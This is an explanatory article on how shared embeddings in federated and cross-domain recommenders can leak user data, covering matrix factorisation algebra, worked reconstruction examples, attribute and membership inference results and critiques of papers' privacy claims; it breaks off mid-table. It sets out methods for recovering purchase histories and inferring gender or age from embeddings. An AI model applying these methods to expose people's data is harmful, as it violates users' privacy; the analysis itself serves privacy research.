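# How shared embeddings leak user data in federated and cross-domain recommendation

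## What do recommenders share when they are trained together?

A recommender system is software that predicts which films, books, songs or products a person will like. It learns from interaction data, the record of which items each user clicked, bought, watched or rated. Many recommenders turn that record into embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers, one for each user and one for each item. Since about 2019, researchers have designed ways for phones and companies to train recommenders together by exchanging embeddings, or changes to them, without moving the interaction data. They hope that embeddings reveal less than a purchase history would. Whether they do depends on which numbers are shared, who sends and receives them, and what the recipient already has.

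Companies train recommenders together because each has limited data of its own. Any single user has rated only a small percentage of the items, and a new customer has rated nothing, which researchers call the cold-start problem. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Cross-Domain Recommendation*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a music service that can make a reasonable guess at a new user's taste from what that person watched on a video platform. Each service, with its own items and interaction data, is a domain, and using what is learned in one domain to improve recommendations in another is called cross-domain recommendation. The simplest method would be to pool the raw records, but privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restrict that, and companies regard their records as assets they would rather not hand over.

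The records are sensitive partly because of what can be inferred from them. *Secure Federated Matrix Factorization* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier findings that a person's preferences, or the embedding learned from them, can reveal age, relationship status, political views and sexual orientation. A single entry can also be sensitive by itself. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that, in a healthcare recommender, learning that a patient has been treated for HIV is more serious than learning that they have been treated for flu. Removing names may not be enough to protect people, because a handful of ratings is often distinctive enough to identify one person in an anonymised dataset.

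### Matrix factorisation

A recommender's data can be represented as a table with a row for every user and a column for every item. A cell holds what the company knows about that user and item, and nearly all the cells are empty. Where users give star ratings or press a thumbs-up button, the cells hold explicit ratings. Otherwise the company uses implicit feedback, meaning behaviour such as purchases, browsing, searches or viewing time.

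Implicit feedback is more plentiful than explicit feedback but harder to interpret. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky built a television recommender from viewing records alone and described the difficulties. Someone who never watched a show may dislike it or may never have heard of it, a purchase may be a gift, and the television may be on while the viewer is asleep. An attacker who recovers such a record can't be sure of the user's motive either, but the purchase or viewing itself is usually the private information.

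Matrix factorisation is a method for filling in the empty cells. In the standard account by Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, every user u gets an embedding p_u and every item i gets an embedding q_i, all of the same length, typically 20 to 100 numbers. The predicted score is the dot product of the two:

predicted score = q_i · p_u

The recommender multiplies the user's and the film's lists position by position and adds up the results. With lists of two numbers, a user at (0.9, −0.2) and a film at (0.8, 0.5) give 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62, while a film at (−0.7, 0.5) gives −0.73, so the recommender ranks the first film higher. Some positions may correspond to something a person would recognise, such as comedy versus drama, but others have no obvious meaning. The full set of item embeddings in one recommender is its item table.

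Training finds the numbers. One common procedure goes through the known ratings one at a time, computes the error e (the real rating minus the predicted one), and nudges both embeddings:

q_i ← q_i + γ(e·p_u − λ·q_i)

p_u ← p_u + γ(e·q_i − λ·p_u)

Here γ sets the step size, and λ is a small penalty that stops the embedding values from growing to fit noise. The first line matters for privacy because, leaving the penalty aside, the change to an item's embedding is the user's embedding multiplied by the error and the step size. Anyone who sees that change for a single rating sees a scaled copy of the user's embedding.

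For implicit feedback, Hu and colleagues compute the user's embedding in one go instead. Write Y for the item table, h_u for the user's history as a list of ones (consumed) and zeros (not consumed), and C_u for a set of weights that grow with how much the user consumed each item. With I for the identity matrix, the embedding that best fits the history is:

x_u = (YᵀC_uY + λI)⁻¹ YᵀC_u h_u

Apart from a few fixed settings, this formula uses only the item table and the user's own interaction data. Someone who has the item table can therefore compute the embedding that any guessed history would produce and compare it with the real one.

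### Phones that send updates to a server

In federated recommendation, each device or company keeps its interaction data and shares only parts of the model. *Stronger Privacy for Federated Collaborative Filtering with Implicit Feedback* (2021) summarises the original scheme, which has one user per device. The server fills an item table with random numbers and sends it to every phone. Each phone computes its user's embedding from the local history, then calculates how the item table should change to fit that history better and sends this change, called an update, to the server. The server combines the updates from all phones to revise the item table, then sends it out for another round.

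The server receives updates to item embeddings, while the phone keeps the ratings and the user embedding. *Personalized Recommendation Models in Federated Settings* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes matrix factorisation as the most common basis for such systems. Newer systems built on neural networks mostly keep the same division. In practice, each training round uses only a sample of the phones, from a total that can reach millions.

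If a phone trained only on items its user had touched, its update would change only those rows of the item table, and the server's operator could read the user's history from the list of changed rows. This problem comes up repeatedly in the attacks. To hide the history, phones usually mix in random items the user never touched. These items also serve as examples of what the user presumably does not want, which implicit feedback otherwise lacks. *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (Mi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) says that adding too many of these items harms the recommendations and overloads the connection, while adding too few exposes the user. The survey calls the parameters that a server collects "privacy-free" but warns elsewhere that they can reveal behaviour.

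The participants in this scheme can be companies instead of phones. Each company trains on the records of all its own users, and the number of participants drops from millions to a handful. *FedCRF* (2026) uses this design for cross-domain recommendation, with participants uploading item embeddings and nothing about individual users.

### One company that sends embeddings to another

A more direct method is to share the embeddings themselves. Suppose a bookshop and a film site have some overlapping users, people with accounts in both domains whose records the companies can match. The bookshop trains its own recommender and sends the film site its embeddings for those people. The numbers in a bookshop embedding have no meaning in the film model, so the film site learns a mapping, a function that turns a bookshop embedding into a film embedding. It learns this from users with enough history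 in both domains. When a bookshop customer with no film history signs up, the film site applies the mapping to their bookshop embedding and uses the result as a starting point.

Methods vary widely in what they share. The survey *Cross-Domain Recommendation* (2021) groups together methods that map or share embeddings of users or items. *One for All, All for One* (2022) passes user embeddings from several domains through an adaptation layer, then weights each by its relevance to the user's embedding in the receiving domain. It does this because an embedding from an unrelated domain, or one trained on too little data, can make recommendations worse.

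The main privacy difference from the phone scheme is that a user embedding, which condenses one identifiable person's whole history, goes to another company. Beková and Alves (2026) note in *Encoded but Exposed* that companies frequently share user and item embeddings with third-party service providers, partly because people assume that lists of numbers no human can read are private.

### Two companies that train one model on matched users

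In vertical federated learning, parties that hold different information about the same users train one model together. In advertising, for example, a publisher knows which ads a person clicked, and an advertising platform knows whether the person then bought anything. *FedAds* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the two can jointly predict purchases.

The companies first use private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that finds the records both hold without revealing the rest to either. During training, the publisher's half of the model turns the publisher's data for each matched click into an embedding and sends it to the advertising platform. The platform combines it with its own embedding, predicts the chance of a purchase and compares the prediction with what the person did. It then computes a gradient, a list of numbers indicating how the publisher's embedding should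 have differed, and sends that back. This exchange repeats throughout training, but the companies never share the publisher's raw data or the platform's purchase records with each other.

Wei and colleagues used a month of data from a working business, containing 11.3 million clicks from 4.1 million users. Both parties belonged to the Alibaba group but still could not share user behaviour with each other. Such cases seem to be uncommon. Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice*, report that very few systems of this kind are in real use. They also examined pairs of related databases drawn from Wikidata and found that only 0.2% had the record-for-record match that most of the algorithms assume. Two companies that both store phone numbers will match their records much better than this, so the figure is more a warning about the algorithms than an estimate of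 how many customers any two firms share.

### Who the attacker is and what the attacker holds

The server operator in a federated scheme sees every update that arrives, unless the phones encrypt it or obscure it with random noise, as differential privacy does formally. A partner company sees the embeddings or gradients that the other company sends. An outsider has to intercept messages to see anything, and *FedCRF* tests its design against such an attacker. Interception is difficult because these systems normally use encrypted connections. Results for an eavesdropper are still useful because a server operator or partner who legitimately receives the same message could run the same attack.

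Most studies assume an honest-but-curious attacker, also called semi-honest. *FedAdOb* (2024) defines this as a party that follows the training protocol faithfully but may try to infer the other parties' private data from what it receives. The other parties have no way to notice, because the attacker does all the extra work on its own machines, using messages it was entitled to receive.

An actively manipulating attacker departs from the protocol, and so can do more than a passive one but also risks discovery. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Federated Matrix Factorization* (2022) allows for an adversary who makes the server add up the updates incorrectly and who may also control some of the users. In vertical federated learning, *LADSG* (2025) separates passive attacks, which analyse the embeddings, from active ones, which distort the training.

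What an attacker already has often matters as much as its position, and the item table is the most useful thing to have. A federated server has this table by design, but a film site that receives a bookshop's user embeddings may lack it and need a substitute.

Auxiliary data is any data the attacker has from elsewhere, such as public item descriptions or the known histories of a few users. Beková and Alves consider attacks that use it especially realistic for recommenders because film descriptions are free to download from sites like IMDb. With suitable substitute data, an attacker can also train a shadow model, which imitates the victim's recommender, and practise the attack on it.

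The last thing recommenders share is matched identities. A partner who knows which customer an embedding belongs to can link whatever it recovers to a name. Mi and colleagues warn that a company with a list of overlapping users might exploit it against a competitor, but they base this warning on incentives and do not measure an attack.

### What an attack recovers, and how to score it

In a reconstruction attack, an attacker tries to recover private data from a shared embedding or update. For example, a film site that receives a woman's embedding from a bookshop could use it to reconstruct the list of books she bought, including a guide to divorce law.

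Interaction membership inference tries to determine whether a user really interacted with a particular item. An employer's analyst, for example, might want to know only whether a certain employee bought a pregnancy test. He and colleagues define the attack more strictly, as deciding whether a particular record was in the training data, and they are right that the two questions can have different answers. If a phone adds random items to its training data, it trains on items its user never touched. Detecting that an item was used in training is then easier than detecting that the user chose it, and only the second is a real breach.

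Attribute inference means deducing a trait that the user never shared. The classic example is guessing a subscriber's gender from film ratings, which an attacker can do without identifying any of the films. Beková and Alves describe earlier work that did this after learning from a small set of users who had disclosed their gender.

The F1 score, which recurs in the results, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the attacker's guesses that are right) and recall (the share of the true items that the attacker found). It runs from 0 to 1. If a person bought 10 books and the attacker names 20, of which 8 are correct, precision is 0.4, recall is 0.8 and F1 is about 0.53.

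Mean reciprocal rank suits attacks that produce a ranked list of candidates. It is the average, over all targets, of 1 divided by the position of the right answer. It equals 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, but an attacker who ranks the right answer first half the time and near the bottom otherwise also scores about 0.5. Both mean reciprocal rank and F1 need a baseline. A random ordering of 1,000 candidates has an expected reciprocal rank below 0.01, so even 0.1 would indicate a substantial leak. An F1 above zero, by contrast, may not indicate a leak, because an attacker can achieve it by guessing bestsellers without having seen any embedding.

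## What can a partner company recover from a user's embedding?

Suppose a bookshop sends a film site only the embedding of one shared customer, a list of 100 numbers. If the film site also has the bookshop's item table, it may be able to work out which books the customer bought. The method uses ordinary algebra and assumes that nobody buys more than a tiny part of the catalogue. Researchers have used it to recover the words in a text from the text's embedding. For embeddings that pass between recommenders, they have measured how well the recipient can guess a person's gender or age, which is a smaller leak.

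### Why an embedding encodes a history

The simplest case is the implicit-feedback formula of Hu and colleagues with every item weighted equally. Write V for the item table, with one row of d numbers per item, and r for the user's history of ones and zeros. The embedding u that minimises the squared errors over all items, plus λ times its own squared length, is then:

u = (VᵀV + λI)⁻¹Vᵀr

Multiplying both sides by the part in brackets gives:

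(VᵀV + λI)u = Vᵀr

An attacker who has u, V and λ can compute the left side, which equals the sum of the vectors of all the items in the history. The attacker then has to find out which items' vectors add up to that sum.

This gives d linear equations, one for each position in the embedding, with one unknown per item. A shop with 10,000 books and embeddings of 100 numbers has 100 equations in 10,000 unknowns. If the unknowns could take any value, there would be infinitely many solutions. But each unknown is either 0 or 1, and almost all are 0 because the customer has bought only a few of the books.

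Real recommenders complicate this a little. The television recommender of Hu and colleagues gives more weight to shows that a person watched a lot, and those weights are private too. This helps the user less than one might expect. If items the user never touched have a weight of 1, the equations rearrange to:

(VᵀV + λI)u = Σ [1 + (c_i − 1)(1 − s_i)] v_i, summed over the items used

Here v_i is an item's vector, c_i is its weight, and s_i = v_i · u is its predicted score, which the attacker can calculate. The left side is the same as before, and the right side is still a sum of the vectors of the items used, but each vector now has an unknown multiplier. An attacker who solves for the multipliers also learns roughly how much the person watched each show.

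With star ratings, by contrast, the recommender usually trains only on the items a user rated. Once training has converged, the user's embedding is proportional to the sum of those items' vectors, each multiplied by the model's remaining error in predicting that item's rating. An item whose rating the model predicts perfectly adds nothing to the sum, so an attacker can't find it this way.

### A worked example with four items

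For example, a catalogue might have four items with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), with λ = 1. The customer has used items 1 and 3. Here VᵀV is 3 times the identity matrix, so the part in brackets is 4 times the identity. The vectors of items 1 and 3 add up to (2, 1), and dividing by 4 gives u = (0.5, 0.25).

The quickest attack is to use the embedding exactly as the bookshop would, and rank the items by dot product.

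| Item | Vector | Dot product with u | In the true history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (1, 1) | 0.75 | yes |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.50 | yes |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.25 | no |
| 4 | (1, −1) | 0.25 | no |

The two items the customer used rank highest, but the ranking doesn't show where the customer's history ends. In a real shop, the top of the list would also include books the customer would enjoy but hasn't bought, because a recommender is designed to find them.

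The attacker can do better by solving the equations. Multiplying u by 4 gives (2, 1), and so:

r₁ + r₃ + r₄ = 2

r₂ + r₃ − r₄ = 1

Of the 16 possible histories, only {1, 3} and {2, 3, 4} satisfy both equations. Most customers use few items, so the attacker guesses the shorter history, which is correct here. The same guess would be wrong for a customer who had used items 2, 3 and 4, because that customer would have exactly the same embedding. But both histories include item 3, so the attacker can be certain that the customer used it, and that may be all the attacker wants to know if item 3 is the guide to divorce law.

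In this example the attacker doesn't need to know λ. λ affects the length of u but not its direction, and no other history adds up to a multiple of (2, 1). That is particular to this small table. In general, an attacker who doesn't know λ can try a range of values, because it is a single number.

### Graph models

Many newer recommenders represent the interaction data as a network, with a link between each user and each item that the user has used. The model has several layers, and each layer mixes a user's vector with the vectors of the linked items. Yang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Graph Learning for Cross-Domain Recommendation*, write one layer as:

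new e_u = a_uu e_u + Σ a_ui e_i, summed over the items the user has used

The weights a are positive and add up to 1. Apart from the first term, this is again a sum of the vectors of the items in the history.

The first term offers some protection because it contains the user's own earlier vector, which an attacker can't subtract without knowing it. But this design passes on the user's vectors from every layer, after adding noise to them. Without the noise, a partner with the user's vectors from two successive layers and the item vectors that entered the second layer would need to guess only one number, a_uu, to isolate the sum over items. The other weights come from a formula that uses the user's vector, the item's vector and the model's parameters, so a partner with the parameters could compute how heavily each candidate item would count relative to the others.

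Some models leave out the user's own term. In the recommender from *PrivNet* (Hu and Yang, 2020), which passes user vectors between domains, a user's vector is a weighted average of the vectors of up to ten items from that person's history. With the four items above and equal weights, a customer who used items 1 and 3 gets (1, 0.5), and no other set of items has that average. If the attacker doesn't know the weights, the vector could also be 75% item 3 and 25% item 4. Still, every mixture that fits gives item 3 at least half the weight.

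### When the history is too long or the embedding too short

The tie between {1, 3} and {2, 3, 4} arises because the example uses small whole numbers. Vectors in a trained recommender have many decimal places, and two different histories would almost never have exactly the same sum. The attacker's real obstacles are rounding and search time. There are about 4 × 10⁶¹ ways to choose 20 items from a catalogue of 10,000, so the attacker cannot check them all.

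Sparse recovery methods find a short combination without checking every possible one. *Action Assembly* (2019) applies them to text-based computer games, to find which words add up to a given vector. The standard formulation looks for the solution with the fewest non-zero entries that satisfies the equations. Whether that solution is unique depends on properties of the dictionary (the table of vectors being added) that are typically hard to compute. One popular method builds the solution one entry at a time. Recovery improved when the program used the fact that word counts are whole numbers and kept several partial solutions instead of one. An attacker on a recommender could do the same, because purchase counts are also whole numbers. *A Survey on Compressive Sensing* (2019) tests several recovery methods on the similar task of working out a text's word counts from the weighted sum of its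 word vectors.

How much can be recovered depends heavily on the method. Summers-Stay, Sutor and Li (2018), in *Representing Sets as Summed Semantic Vectors*, averaged word vectors of 300 numbers each and tried to recover the words from a dictionary of 100,000. Looking for the dictionary vectors nearest to the average worked for only 2 words. A standard sparse recovery method with one fixed setting worked for 5. A third method worked for 36. It ran the sparse recovery method over its whole range of settings, kept the 300 strongest candidates and then solved the equations exactly.

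They also calculated how large a set theory allows for a dictionary of 10,000 vectors:

| Numbers in each vector | Set size recoverable in most cases | Set size below which recovery is always exact |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 3 |
| 300 | 41 | 11 |
| 600 | 97 | 25 |

Matrix factorisation typically represents each user with 20 to 100 numbers. Based on the first row, an attacker with the item table could often recover the whole history of someone who had bought ten books, but usually not of someone who had bought fifty. With a larger catalogue, the attacker could recover only shorter histories in full.

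These figures come from word vectors, so they are only a rough guide to recommenders, and an attacker might do better. Summers-Stay and colleagues looked for weights of any size, while someone attacking the simplest kind of recommender knows that every weight is 0 or 1. With a dictionary of about 538,000 words, Summers-Stay and colleagues could recover up to around 20 unrelated words but more than 90 related ones, and many people's purchases are related too. Training a recommender also raises the scores of items the user has used, so plain ranking should work better on its embeddings than the nearest-vector search did on averaged word vectors.

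Summers-Stay and colleagues worked with word vectors that had been averaged, so the equations held exactly. They may not hold exactly in a recommender, because training often stops before the embedding reaches its ideal value, and in a neural network the embedding may not be a weighted sum of item vectors at all. Summers-Stay and colleagues found that their method tolerates some noise, which would help when training stops early but not necessarily when the embedding isn't a weighted sum.

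Some embeddings are too small to hold a complete history, whatever method the attacker uses. Yang and colleagues use vectors of 8 numbers and two layers, so each domain passes on 16 numbers per user, or 512 bits at the usual 32 bits per number. Their book data contain 501,153 books, and every user has at least 96 interactions. Identifying one set of 96 books among all possible sets takes about 1,300 bits. Reading habits are more predictable than random choice, so fewer bits would be enough in practice, but habits would have to be far more predictable for 512 bits to identify the full list. A partner could still learn what sort of books the user likes, and perhaps identify a few titles.

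### When the partner lacks the item table

So far the attacker has had V. A partner company often won't, and a single user embedding then means very little. The reason is that the bookshop could rotate all its user and item vectors by the same angle without changing any recommendation. A quarter turn takes the customer's embedding from (0.5, 0.25) to (−0.25, 0.5), and item 3 from (1, 1) to (−1, 1). Their dot product is still 0.75. In general, for any rotation Q:

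(Qv) · (Qu) = v · u

The penalty term doesn't change either, because rotation preserves length. Training can therefore end at any of these rotated versions, depending on its random starting values. A film site with one embedding can't tell which version it has, or what any of the positions stand for.

This may be why some designers treat hiding the item table as sufficient. *A Privacy-Preserving Framework with Multi-Modal Data for Cross-Domain Recommendation* (Wang, Sang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system that reveals user features but hides item features, and says this makes inferring the original ratings "impossible". That is about right for a single embedding, but partners usually receive embeddings for thousands of customers at once, and rotation leaves the distances between them unchanged. The film site can therefore see which customers have similar taste in books. If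 one of them has publicly reviewed everything they read, the site can make a reasonable guess about the others.

The film site can do this more systematically by training a decoder, a model that estimates which items contributed to an embedding. It needs auxiliary data, here the book histories of some overlapping users, which it might get from public reviews or from customers who chose to link their accounts. It trains the decoder to predict these users' known purchases from their embeddings, then applies it to everyone else. The rotation no longer matters because the decoder is trained on rotated embeddings.

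The simplest decoder has, for each book, one weight for every number in the embedding. If embeddings have 100 numbers, the film site would therefore probably want at least a few hundred known customers, including several who bought the book in question. It would learn nothing specific about books that none of them had bought. If the bookshop retrains its recommender from scratch, the new embeddings may be rotated, which would make the old decoder fail. The film site could largely fix this by finding the rotation that best aligns the old and new embeddings of the same customers.

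Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, show how much a decoder of this general type can find without the item table. They work at Amazon and wanted to make embeddings understandable to the companies that use them. Using only the embeddings, they first train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Then, for each direction, they give a language model the histories of some users who score high on it and some who don't, and have it name the pattern. Anyone can then type a description such as "new parent" and get a ranking of all the users.

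Kozaczuk and colleagues tested whether embeddings could be used to find new parents and people who had moved home. They used purchases by 5,027 American shoppers who had also answered a survey about events in their lives. Each embedding had 128 numbers and summarised a shopper's purchases by product category. For each event, they ranked the shoppers by how likely they seemed to have experienced it, then took as many people from the top as had reported it in the survey. People who had reported the event were on average 5.3 times as common in this group as among all users. Given one person who had reported the event and one who hadn't, the ranking placed the first higher about 72% of the time. This is well short of certainty about any individual, but it may be accurate enough to be useful to a marketer or a stalker.

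Kozaczuk and colleagues also tested film-watching, using embeddings from two neural recommenders trained on MovieLens, a public set of film ratings. The task was to find users who had watched at least three films of a described kind. Such users were about 2.5 times as common at the top of the rankings as in the whole population. This is the closest the experiments come to recovering interaction data, and it recovers only kinds of films, not individual titles. The embeddings stayed within one domain, and the researchers had every user's history, though they needed only the example users' histories to name the patterns. They warn that anyone with the embeddings and those example histories could use the method to infer sensitive traits.

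A partner may also be able to get the item table, or a close approximation. In many federated recommenders the server sends the table to every phone, so a partner could sign up as an ordinary user and extract it. If a company builds its item vectors from product descriptions, an attacker can often match the vectors to the products, as the tests in *Encoded but Exposed* showed. Some recommenders are designed to decode a user's embedding with content vectors. *Long-Term Embeddings for Balanced Personalization* (2026) describes one that compresses a user's history of zeros and ones into an embedding, then decodes it with a fixed table of item-content vectors. Because that table isn't trained on customer data, a partner with the catalogue and the same content model could perhaps rebuild it.

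A partner that has the table can also produce the list of items the bookshop would recommend to the customer, and could try to infer the customer's past clicks from it. *On the User Behavior Leakage from Recommender System Exposure* (2022) presents an attack of this kind. The attacker encodes the items a recommender shows someone and decodes a likely click history from them, without knowing which of those items the person clicked.

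### What recipients can infer about gender and age

Attribute inference needs much less information from an embedding than reconstruction does. The attacker wants one answer per person, such as gender, and many items contribute evidence for it. Hu and Yang point out that 50 films in MovieLens have ratings only from women and 350 only from men.

The strongest cross-domain results come from *Camouflaged Variational Graph AutoEncoder Against Attribute Inference Attacks for Cross-Domain Recommendation* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which tested several attack models on the knowledge about users that one domain transfers to another. On average, the attacks inferred gender with an accuracy of 0.83 and age group with an accuracy of 0.39. The best attack reached 0.88 for gender and 0.46 for age group.

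The transferred knowledge leaks both gender and age. The best attack predicts gender more accurately, but the age leak is larger relative to its baseline. Xiong and colleagues report that this attack beat random inference by 25% for gender and 64% for age. These must be relative gains, since the accuracy for age was 0.46 and a gain of 64 percentage points would put the baseline below zero. They imply that someone without the transferred knowledge would get gender right for about 71 people in 100 and age right for about 28. With it, the best attacker would get gender right for about 88 and age right for 46.

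Hu and Yang's earlier attack was less impressive when compared with simple guessing. They trained their attack model on 80% of the users, using their known traits, and tested it on the rest. With no defence in place, it predicted gender correctly for 75.6% of MovieLens users and 75.4% of users of the check-in service Foursquare. But about 72% of MovieLens users are men, so always guessing "male" would do nearly as well there. The model also put 65.3% of MovieLens users in the correct one of three age groups. When Hu and Yang used a program to sort the transferred vectors into two clusters, the match between the clusters and gender was only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

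Both "domains" also came from the same service, either MovieLens split by the films' release year or Foursquare split by date. The attack would work the same way between companies, but embeddings from a separate bookshop might contain more or less information about gender than embeddings of old films do.

A partner may need far fewer people with known traits than Hu and Yang assumed. In *Making Users Indistinguishable*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave their attackers the embeddings and gender of 10% of users. They used two film datasets and one music dataset, and each test stayed within a single domain. The attackers guessed the gender of the other users with an average accuracy of 0.68, ranging from 0.62 to 0.75 depending on the data, the recommender and the attack. This is a clear but modest leak if the baseline is 0.5. The test groups do seem to have been balanced, because in some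 of the same tests an attacker that put nearly everyone in one group was right only about half the time. If the groups had instead matched the full datasets, where men outnumber women by more than two to one, always guessing "male" could have beaten 0.68.

None of this shows that the recipients could have recovered purchases. An embedding of sixteen numbers is too small to encode a list of 96 books, but it can easily encode a person's gender and age group.

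### Claims that partners can recover purchases

No published experiment appears to have recovered the individual items a user interacted with from embeddings that one domain passed to another. Papers that propose cross-domain recommenders often claim this is possible, usually to explain why their design needs protection, but they don't run the attack.

Yang and colleagues write that an attacker can "easily" obtain a user's private ratings from shared embeddings. They argue that each layer of a graph model is a function of user and item embeddings, which an attacker could try to invert. The argument is reasonable, but recovering ratings this way seems unlikely to be easy when a vector has only 8 numbers and there are half a million books. Their score for how much an attack reveals measures how close the attacker gets to the original embeddings, not how many ratings the attacker recovers. Wang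 and colleagues likewise warn that sharing user embeddings makes it easier for outsiders to infer private information, because the embeddings are linked to ratings. Samra, Sukhorukov and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *Cross-Domain Sequential Recommendation with Representation-Level User Transfer*, and simply acknowledge that their system has no dedicated mechanism against attacks that reconstruct histories.

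Several experiments come close to measuring what a partner could recover from a user's embedding. *FedPCL-CDR* (2024) simulates an attacker who intercepts user features on their way to a server and trains a neural network to reconstruct the original user embeddings. It scores the attack by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the reconstructed and real values. This score is hard to interpret as a privacy result, because an attacker would still have to infer purchases from even a perfect copy of the embedding, and an imperfect copy might be enough to identify a few items. *FedCRF* does measure how well an attacker can recover interactions, but from item embeddings rather than user embeddings.

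The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025) describes CDRMIA, an attack on cross-domain recommenders meant to infer whether a person's data were used in the source domain, the target domain or both. The attacker uses the target domain's recommendations and part of the person's behaviour, and one clue is how closely the embeddings from the two domains align. This shows that traces of one domain can reach the other's recommendations. However, the attack does not identify which items the person used.

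The closest to full reconstruction comes from attacks on recommenders built on large language models, which receive the user's history as text in a prompt. *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems* (2025) reconstructs those prompts from the models' numerical outputs, using a program that turns vectors back into text and then refines its guess with a similarity check. The reconstructed prompts included preference histories and sensitive personal details, and the attack worked in two domains and on two recommenders. However, these recommenders produced their outputs from titles supplied as text. Matrix factorisation compresses a user's history much more heavily, so the result may not carry over to its user embeddings.

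The missing experiment would be easy to run, because public Amazon data already include people who bought both books and films. A researcher could train a book recommender, give its user embeddings to a simulated film site, and compare the attacker's F1 score with the score from guessing only bestsellers. Repeating the test with histories and embeddings of different lengths, with and without the item table, would be the most useful part. The equations suggest that the results would differ widely. A partner with the table and 100 numbers per user might recover nearly the full history of a customer who had bought five books. If it had only 8 numbers per user and no table, it would probably learn little more about a heavy reader than their favourite genres.

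## Does sharing only item embeddings protect users?

A company that won't share user embeddings can share item embeddings instead, which don't belong to particular customers. This is probably much safer for popular items, but the protection is much weaker for an item that only one or two people have bought.

### The case for sending only item embeddings

In 2019, Gao, Chen and colleagues, in *Cross-domain Recommendation Without Sharing User-relevant Data*, proposed this for companies whose catalogues overlap. IMDb and the Chinese review site Douban, for example, cover many of the same films. Their method has three steps:

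1. The sending company trains an ordinary recommender, such as matrix factorisation, on its own interaction data.
2. It sends the other company the embeddings of the items that both carry, and nothing about users.
3. The receiving company trains its own recommender with these vectors as an extra input. For each of its users, it takes a weighted average of the received vectors for films that person has watched, and blends this with the user embedding it has learned itself.

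Their privacy argument is that item vectors have "no explicit semantics", so the risk to users "can be kept to a minimum". Gao, Li and colleagues (2021) repeat it in an extended version, *Cross-domain Recommendation with Bridge-Item Embeddings*. The argument as stated is weak, because a user embedding has no explicit meaning either, yet an attacker with the item table can still decode it.

A better reason to expect protection is that each item vector pools many people. In a matrix factorisation that weights every cell equally, the formula for an item mirrors the one for a user. Write P for the table of user embeddings, with one row p_u per user, and v_i for the vector of item i:

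(PᵀP + λI)v_i = Σ p_u, summed over the people who used item i

In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, MovieLens was the sender and Netflix the receiver. The average shared film had about 408 viewers at the sender, so any one viewer contributed very little to the film's vector. In the other experiment, between the Chinese video services Tencent Video and iQiyi, the average was about 65. Catalogues usually contain many obscure items with far fewer users than the average.

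The vectors are useful to the receiver because they carry information about behaviour. Gao and colleagues tested how often a film that a Netflix user had watched ranked in the top ten when mixed with 99 random others. With the MovieLens vectors this happened for 57.8% of users, against 51.8% for the same model without them and 54.8% for a method that pooled both services' raw records. On the video services the vectors helped less, raising the figure from 58.6% to 60.4%, while pooling the raw records gave 66.0%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors encode which items the same people tend to rate. Their 2019 experiments measured recommendation quality and did not include an attack.

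### How an item vector encodes its buyers

Two books with exactly the same buyers have the same sum on the right-hand side of the formula, and therefore the same vector. Books with many buyers in common usually have similar vectors. But books with similar vectors don't always have many buyers in common, because different people with similar taste also produce similar sums.

Items with close embeddings can still have mostly different buyers. Suppose the four vectors from the earlier worked example, (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), belong to customers instead of items, and each book's vector is the sum of its buyers' vectors. If customers 1 and 3 bought one book and customers 2, 3 and 4 bought another, both books get the vector (2, 1). Inferring from this that the books had the same buyers would be wrong for three of the four customers, since only customer 3 bought both.

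The receiver can sometimes do better than compare vectors. It doesn't have P, but in the simplest recommender it may not need it. If training has fully converged, with the same penalty λ on both tables, then PᵀP equals VᵀV, which anyone with the full item table V can compute. On the user side, (VᵀV + λI)p_u is the sum of the vectors of the items in that user's history. Putting the two together gives:

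(VᵀV + λI)²v_i = Σ v_j, summed over every purchase by everyone who bought item i

The receiver can calculate the left side. The right side combines the purchases of everyone who bought the item, and the receiver has to work out which items it contains. If the item has only one buyer, the sum covers only that person's purchases, and the receiver is in as good a position as an attacker who has that person's embedding and the item table.

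The receiver can solve for the items if there are few enough of them. Based on Summers-Stay and colleagues' calculations for word vectors, 100 numbers are usually enough to recover about 11 items from a catalogue of 10,000. One customer's ten purchases are within that limit, but the combined purchases of twenty such customers are far beyond it. The receiver wouldn't need to know which books had a single buyer, because it could try every vector and keep those that a short list of items fits almost exactly.

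This result comes from algebra rather than a measured attack, and it would probably be weaker in a real system, where companies often stop training early or give cells unequal weights. In Gao and colleagues' scheme, the receiver also gets only the items that both companies carry, so it can't compute VᵀV for the whole catalogue, and some of the purchases it is looking for may be missing from its table. Still, the equation shows that users' privacy depends far more on how many people are behind each vector than on whether anyone can interpret the numbers.

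### The similarity-based inference attack

*FedCRF* describes one of the few attempts to measure what item embeddings reveal about users. The attacker intercepts the item embeddings that companies upload to a server, then tries to name the people who used a given product:

1. Compute the similarity between the product's vector and every other item vector.
2. Keep the closest one, three or five items.
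3. Look up who used those neighbours, and guess that the same people used the product.
4. Compare the guesses with the true list of users, using the F1 score.

The scores ranged from 0.0086 to 0.0538, and using more neighbours made them worse. For kitchen products with 14 buyers each, an attacker who named 14 people per product would get about one name right for every five products. The researchers conclude that their design effectively protects users.

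That conclusion needs a baseline, which the experiment lacks. A very crude one is to label every customer of the shop as a buyer of every product. This finds all the true buyers, but with very low precision. The last column below shows this baseline's F1, estimated from the size of each dataset by assuming that every product has the average number of buyers.

| Dataset | F1 with one neighbour | F1 with five neighbours | F1 from naming everyone (estimate) |
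|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.0133 | 0.0107 | 0.0016 |
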